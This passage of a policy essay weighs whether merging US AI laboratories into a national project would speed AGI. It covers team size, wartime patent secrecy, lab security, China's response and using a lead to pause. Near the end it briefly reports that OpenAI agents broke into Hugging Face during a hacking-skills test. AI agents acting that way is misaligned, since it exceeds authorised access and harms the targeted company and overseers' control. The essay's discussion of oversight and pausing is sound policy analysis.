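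Here *a* is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, *D* is 0.4. A high score means that people treated the paper as a new starting point.

Scores fell steadily as teams grew from one member to 50, with the typical paper dropping 70 percentiles in the ranking, the typical patent 30 and the typical software project 50. The pattern also held when the same scientist worked in teams of different sizes, so differences between the people who join large and small teams don't fully explain it. Large teams more often developed recent, popular ideas, and their work tended to attract more citations.

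Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, while the report on the first Gemini models lists more than 900 contributors. Training a frontier model needs a large team, but a small one may be enough to develop the ideas behind it.

The study is only indirect evidence about merging laboratories, because it counts authors per paper, not employees per organisation. A merged project could employ thousands of people in groups of five. The effect of a merger would depend on whether those groups could get compute for ideas that the project's leaders did not favour. When companies are separate, a team whose idea is rejected at one can take it to another.

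### What wartime secrecy orders did to later inventions

The US patent office was already issuing secrecy orders on inventions during the Second World War, before the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies these orders, which numbered about 11,200 and covered roughly one in 25 patent applications. They applied to radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other technologies. The study excludes Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret for much longer.

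Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with other patents would be unfair. Gross instead relied on the government's cancellation of nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, which meant that an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, then checked whether the gap varied with the length of secrecy. He also compared them with about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

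Gross counted citations in later patents to measure how much other inventors built on each one. For companies outside the government's wartime research programme, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than one filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer, relative to comparable open patents. He found no such pattern among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. The longer secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of inventions over the following three or four years, after which the difference faded.

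But Gross found no clear difference across all the patents together, or for companies with wartime research contracts. Those companies could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners, which may have protected them. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so the data miss some of the earliest follow-on work.

Companies with a large share of their patents under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the same field, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Gross thinks these companies more likely reduced their research than kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, because large companies would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

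This suggests that a secret national AI project would slow the people outside it more than the people inside. Its own researchers could still share methods, unless managers compartmentalised the work as Groves did on the Manhattan Project. If each team learned less from the other teams in the project than it had learned from competitors before the merger, the merger would reduce the flow of ideas.

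### How ideas spread between AI laboratories

Ideas in AI spread most easily through published papers. Alba and Love point out that the transformer, which Google developed, powers both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's own chatbot. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design within a year of Google's 2017 paper, without paying Google or needing its permission. In 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Meta and others soon trained smaller models on far more data.

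People also carry know-how with them when they change jobs. Shazeer helped write the transformer paper at Google, left in 2021 to found a start-up, returned in 2024 to help lead Gemini, and joined OpenAI in 2026. He can remember which experiments failed at Google, even though he cannot legally take its code. California, where many AI researchers work, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

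Frontier laboratories were already sharing less of their research before governments showed any interest in merging them. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training data and compute, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all three, citing competition and safety. Google published the size of its PaLM model in 2022 but not that of its successor a year later. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff to share discoveries only after Google had used them in products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some important papers on generative AI by six months.

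The American companies now tell one another far less about their best methods than they did in 2020, though they still publish some work, especially on safety and on scientific uses of AI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have been much more open about how they build their models.

The spillover term *s*, the share of rivals' work that each laboratory already gets, is probably lower than in 2020, so a merged project would gain more by opening the laboratories' files to all its researchers. A government would also have less published research left to suppress, so the greater loss would probably come from restricting researchers' movement and conversation, through security clearances and rules about what they could say after leaving.

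### Can secrecy protect a lead?

A government might accept slower research if secrecy slowed its rivals even more. Suppose that a leading country and a follower both improve by 14 points a year on some index. Secrecy reduces the leader's progress to 12 points a year, because its researchers talk to fewer people. It reduces the follower's to nine, because the follower can no longer copy the leader. After two years the leader is six points further ahead, but its own best model is four points worse than it would have been without secrecy.

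Gross offers some support for this reasoning. Until 1945, new technical words from the secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than words from open patents. Their use then jumped, so the secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. He also suggests that established companies may benefit from secrecy because it delays competitors who might have built on their work.

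Celera had a similar advantage because it could read the public project's data every day while restricting how others used its own. But such an advantage lasts only as long as the other side stays open. If American secrecy led Chinese laboratories to stop publishing, American researchers would lose access to Chinese research.

Secrecy about methods has protected AI leads only briefly so far. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid its full reasoning from users. The release still showed that the approach worked, which gave competitors good reason to try it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar results in mathematics and coding. A state project that released no models could also hide which approaches work, but it would give up income from customers and what developers learn from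 them. It would also have to protect its weights and methods from spies, which the Manhattan Project failed to do with the design of the bomb.

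## Would one national project be faster than several competing laboratories?

A government might find it easier to protect AI methods from foreign spies at one laboratory than at five. This is a central argument for a single American or allied project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Supporters often add that one project would build AGI sooner, but this claim needs a separate argument because a well-guarded project could still be slow.

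### What supporters expect to gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, is mainly a forecast. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will have agreed more or less voluntarily to merge, a few hundred researchers will have moved to a secure site, and Congress will be paying for chips and power on a vast scale. The laboratories could remain private contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are. He would also like allies to join, on the model of the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

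Most of Aschenbrenner's reasons for a national project concern security and control. He thinks start-ups cannot protect their models from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should command a technology with such military power. He also expects competing companies to neglect safety. He devotes little more than a sentence to speed, arguing that the West should bring together its best scientists and every chip it can find. He does not estimate how much time this would save.

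In November 2024 the twelve members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, unanimously approved the *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" AGI. Congress would fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a DX rating, the highest level of government priority. The recommendation doesn't call for the companies to merge. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it had to mean contracts with companies, with the details left to the executive branch. The government could sign such contracts with several laboratories and leave them competing.

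The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, similarly urged "moonshot" programmes for AGI modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*.

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and data centre builders. They conclude that a national project would have to delay China's progress and secure American research against theft before trying to advance. They argue that without good security, faster American research would help China at least as much as the United States.

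They also report that most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. They therefore suggest a public-private partnership in which officials oversee the project, including its security and control. They think private investors already fund capability research very effectively, so public money should go mainly to security, oversight and keeping AI systems under control.

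| Proposal | What it would combine | Argument about speed | Main other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Laboratories, researchers and allies' resources | One effort could use the best scientists and all available chips | Security, military command, time for safety work |
| USCC | Nothing necessarily | Long contracts and first claim on supplies | Staying ahead of China |
| Harris and Harris | Possibly the laboratories, in a partnership with the state | Fewer legal delays for power plants and data centres | Security, control of AI systems, oversight |

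Only Aschenbrenner's argument about speed depends on merging the laboratories. Contracts, priority ratings and faster permits could all help laboratories that remained separate.

### Objections to a merger

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, responded to the Commission within days in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages. The Obsolete Newsletter likewise called the Commission's evidence "threadbare". Ball also doubted the comparison with the bomb, arguing that AGI might be more like electricity or the computer, which armies depend on but which a single weapons project would not have been the best way to develop.

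His practical questions are who would lead the project and who would choose between the companies' technical approaches. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gives a general reason to worry about that choice. He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and learn which ones work. Under nationalisation, officials would have to decide which companies and technical solutions to support. Thierer also applies this objection to equity stakes and profit-sharing, but it is weaker there because a government can own shares in several companies that continue to make different choices.

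Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, expects pooled compute to help a single project move faster, but thinks bureaucracy, less innovation and foreign interference could cancel the benefit. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising would probably be bad overall, though Forethought calls the research note rough and the answer very uncertain. Its main objection is to the concentration of power, because a single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct and less reason to sell its best models to the public.

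*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, more because of the risk of foreign interference than bureaucracy. They argue that a conspicuous American bid to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would provoke other powers to stop it. Rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Only months earlier, Schmidt's think tank had recommended programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

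### The cost of the transition

A merged project could be about nine months ahead of the best-supplied American laboratory in training compute, if it could use everyone's chips at once. It would lose some of that lead while it reorganised. If research runs at a fraction *f* of its normal speed for *T* months, the project falls behind by

(1 − *f*)*T*

months. Eighteen months at half speed would use up the whole nine-month gain. Eighteen months at 80% of normal speed would cost less than four months.

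There is no good precedent for how long the disruption would last. Google spent several months coordinating before it merged its two AI groups, then took more than seven months to announce a model, even though it already owned both groups. Aschenbrenner wants the government to start a couple of years before the decisive period, partly to allow time to build a working merged laboratory. Legal disputes could prolong the disruption. When Ball was writing, federal officials were investigating or suing several of the companies that a national project would have to bring together.

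The laboratories could carry on as usual during the two years of preparation, while lawyers negotiated and builders prepared the new site. Most of the lost research time would come later, when researchers moved, adapted their software and waited for managers to decide which overlapping projects to keep. Moving one laboratory at a time would limit the disruption but also delay the benefits of pooling.

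### Who would stay?

Pay is probably the easiest problem to solve in keeping researchers. The US government caps ordinary civil-service salaries at roughly $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers can earn, but staff at a contractor-run laboratory do not have to be civil servants. Harris and Harris suggest letting private investors earn returns from models that the project can safely sell. The project could offer a similar arrangement to employees, many of whom now own valuable shares.

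Nationality rules would be harder to avoid. Harris and Harris report that Chinese citizens make up a large fraction of researchers at American frontier laboratories, and that China pressures people with relatives there, including some US citizens. They admit that the project would lose talent by excluding such people. They recommend expanding a scheme that lets US national laboratories give foreign staff limited access to classified information. They would also replace the ordinary top-secret clearance process, which their interviewees consider too slow and not thorough enough.

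The Manhattan Project faced the same dilemma. Its many foreign-born scientists included Enrico Fermi, an Italian citizen who led the construction of the first reactor, and Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union. A rule strict enough to keep Fuchs out could easily have excluded Fermi as well.

Harris and Harris also want to move cleared researchers to new offices far from cities, continuously monitor them and their communications, and inspect their personal phones and laptops. They accept that these measures would slow research and frustrate researchers, but expect them to be tolerated by many of the best, who see AI as a calling. That may be true of some, but strong convictions can also make people leave, as they did when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

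The number of departures a merger could absorb depends on how much the laboratories already learn from one another. Suppose *n* equal laboratories merge, and each was already getting a share *s* of the benefit of every rival's research. The merged project will have less effective research input than each laboratory had before if the fraction of staff who leave exceeds

(1 − *s*)(*n* − 1)/*n*

| Share of rivals' work that each laboratory already gets | Departures that cancel the gain from merging five laboratories |
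|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 20% |

The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, so losing a few exceptional people could do more damage than it implies. If compute limits progress more than staff do, losing researchers would slow the project less. Nobody has published a reliable survey of how many researchers would accept the conditions that Harris and Harris describe.

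### Protection against foreign governments

Security specialists often use a five-level scale that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in 2024. A laboratory at level 4 should withstand most standard operations by the most capable foreign intelligence services, and one at level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. An expert who works with frontier laboratories told Harris and Harris that reaching level 4 would take at least a year and a half to two years and a massive investment. Level 5 would almost certainly require new data centres.

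Level 5 involves keeping model weights on a completely isolated network, disabling most hardware connections and checking devices regularly. Engineers also have to stop attackers from reading a computer's activity through its power use or radio emissions. Researchers who now install open-source software whenever they need it would have to wait for approval.

Some protection is cheap. A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre, and the site's head of security said this would put the centre out of action for at least six months. Harris and Harris estimate that preventing such an attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Readers cannot check these claims because Harris and Harris redacted the method and the component. Many of their other claims, including that China has almost certainly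 infiltrated every American frontier laboratory, also depend on anonymous interviews.

If the government required level 5 protection at every laboratory, it would slow separate companies as well as a merged project, so the slowdown would matter little in deciding whether to merge. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and could use one team of specialists. Forethought points out that it would also be a more attractive target, and that a project with enough buildings and employees could have more weak points than several smaller ones.

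The need for security weakens one argument for merging, though. Harris and Harris report that intelligence specialists consider the links between distant data centres too vulnerable, so the most sensitive training would have to take place in one region. But the nine-month head start from pooled compute depends on a merged project using chips at all the laboratories' existing sites. A government could build a single huge site instead, but gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. By then, the largest laboratories would probably have several times as many chips as when the project began.

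A project could compromise by keeping its best models and final training runs at the secure site and doing ordinary experiments elsewhere. Researchers could then work faster, but thieves could still steal the methods the experiments revealed. Harris and Harris warn that an expert can pass on some of these methods in a ten-minute conversation.

### Betting on one method

The debate over the Commission's proposal shows that a technical plan can quickly go out of date. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner expected training clusters costing $100 billion and later $1 trillion. Three months later OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by doing more computation after the user asked a question. Ball noted in November that this might call for different data centres, closer to large cities, and asked whether the Department of Defense would choose the right mix of data centres.

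Companies have since spent heavily on both kinds of computing, so a project that built the giant clusters would not have wasted its money. But it could still have been slow to develop reasoning models if its leaders had seen them as a distraction. The greater danger is that managers give a better method too little compute for too long, rather than that they choose a useless one.

Google recently took about a year to recover from neglecting coding, even though its competitors were selling better coding models. If a national project had a 30% chance of making a similar mistake, and took two years to correct it because it had no domestic competitors to learn from, the extra year would mean an expected delay of 3.6 months. This is only an illustration, but a delay of that size would offset much of the gain from pooling compute.

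A merged project could reduce the risk by giving several teams their own budgets and letting them disagree. Forethought goes further and suggests that a central project could do only the expensive initial training and safety tests, then give several companies access to slightly less advanced models to adapt and sell. This would preserve competition in products and some kinds of research, but not in initial training, where a mistake by the central project would affect every company.

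### How China might respond

The United States could not hide a national AI project. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that foreign governments would notice its enormous energy use. They expect China to speed up its own work and obstruct the American project, perhaps by quietly delaying exports of transformers, generators and other parts that American data centres need.

They do not think the risk of provoking China is a strong reason to avoid a national project, because China is already trying hard. It announced a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure within days of the announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's private data centre programme. If that was a reaction to Stargate, American companies can provoke China without being nationalised. But a merger announced as a race for superintelligence might alarm Chinese leaders more than several companies selling chatbots.

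China could also respond by merging its own laboratories. If training runs grow fivefold a year in both countries, combining five equal laboratories would gain China a year, compared with about nine months for the American merger. Both countries would build more powerful models sooner, but the American lead would shrink by three months.

Export controls would limit this response, because Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips to combine. But China may be able to build data centres faster. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and fill it with chips that were going to separate companies at the time. China's laboratories have not merged since, so nobody has tested whether its government could do this quickly.

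A single project might slow China down by giving it less to copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a project that kept its models private could remove an important source of help. But a government could also restrict access to the most capable models without merging their developers. The Committee's proposals include sharing information about threats, penalising illicit extraction and building American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models.

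Forethought expects research to be harder to steal from a single national project, but it also expects China to try harder because the project would hold all of America's best research. It is unsure which effect would be larger.

Harris and Harris would add offensive operations to delay China's AI programme. If these worked, the United States could extend its lead without making any progress of its own. They could also provoke retaliation against the data centres that American researchers depend on, the kind of escalation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear.

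### Using a lead to slow down

Some supporters want a single project to be faster so that it can build a lead over China, then pause for safety work once its models approach a dangerous level. Aschenbrenner gives the example of delaying a training run by three months because tests of a model's behaviour are ambiguous. A company that did this alone would risk losing its position to another American company, so separate laboratories would have to coordinate.

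The time available for a pause is roughly

*P* = *L* + *g* − *c* − *r*

where *L* is the existing lead, *g* is the gain from merging, *c* is the time lost in the transition, and *r* is the time that the rival gains by speeding up or stealing research. With a seven-month lead and a nine-month gain, the project could pause for 16 months if nothing went wrong. If the transition cost six months and China gained another six, only four months would remain. The United States would then have had more time for a pause without the merger.

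Officials would have to make this decision without knowing *L*. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites 2026 estimates of three to seven months, and quotes a security specialist who points out that China also operates models it has not made public. A cautious government that wanted to stay ahead could count on only three months. It might also discover after pausing that a spy had already copied its model, and that its lead had therefore been small when the pause began.

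Forethought argues that if a government justifies a project by the need to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to stop at the critical time, however large their lead. The decision to stop would fall to people who had built their careers on winning the race. Aschenbrenner accepts that the government might manage the project badly, but he trusts a public chain of command more than competing companies.

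If each country could verify that the other had stopped training, neither would need to be far ahead to pause. Harris and Harris would accept only verification methods that do not rely on trust, such as tamper-proof monitors on chips, and think these are still years away. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a more ambitious alternative, in which several governments develop AGI together. A project that included all the leading countries would remove much of the pressure to race, although an alliance of democracies could still seem threatening to countries outside it.

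### Speed or control over speed

People can agree on how fast a single project would be and still disagree about whether to create one. Suppose everyone accepted that a merger would delay AGI by a year. Someone mainly worried about competition from China would oppose it, while someone who thinks researchers do not yet know how to control such systems might support it because of the delay. If everyone instead expected the merger to save a year, the second person would want to know who could order a pause and whether they would use that power.

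The incidents of summer 2026 led some industry leaders to want more control over the speed of AI development. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and in August, OpenAI paused part of its training. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators in laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. By the end of November, Amodei was suggesting that the government should be able to block training runs or releases.

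These proposals address Aschenbrenner's worry that competing companies could not slow down together, but they do not require a merger. Forethought had already suggested requiring a central body's approval for any attempt to train a significantly more capable model. The government could then stop several laboratories at once while leaving each free to choose its own methods.

A licensing system would require officials to understand research at several companies, any of which might try to hide how much progress it had made. It would also give spies more places to attack than a single site would.

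Other leaders disagreed that the industry should slow down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg delayed one of his company's models over safety concerns but suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump promised in late September never to "stifle" AI. A president with that view might never use a national project's single chain of command to pause work.
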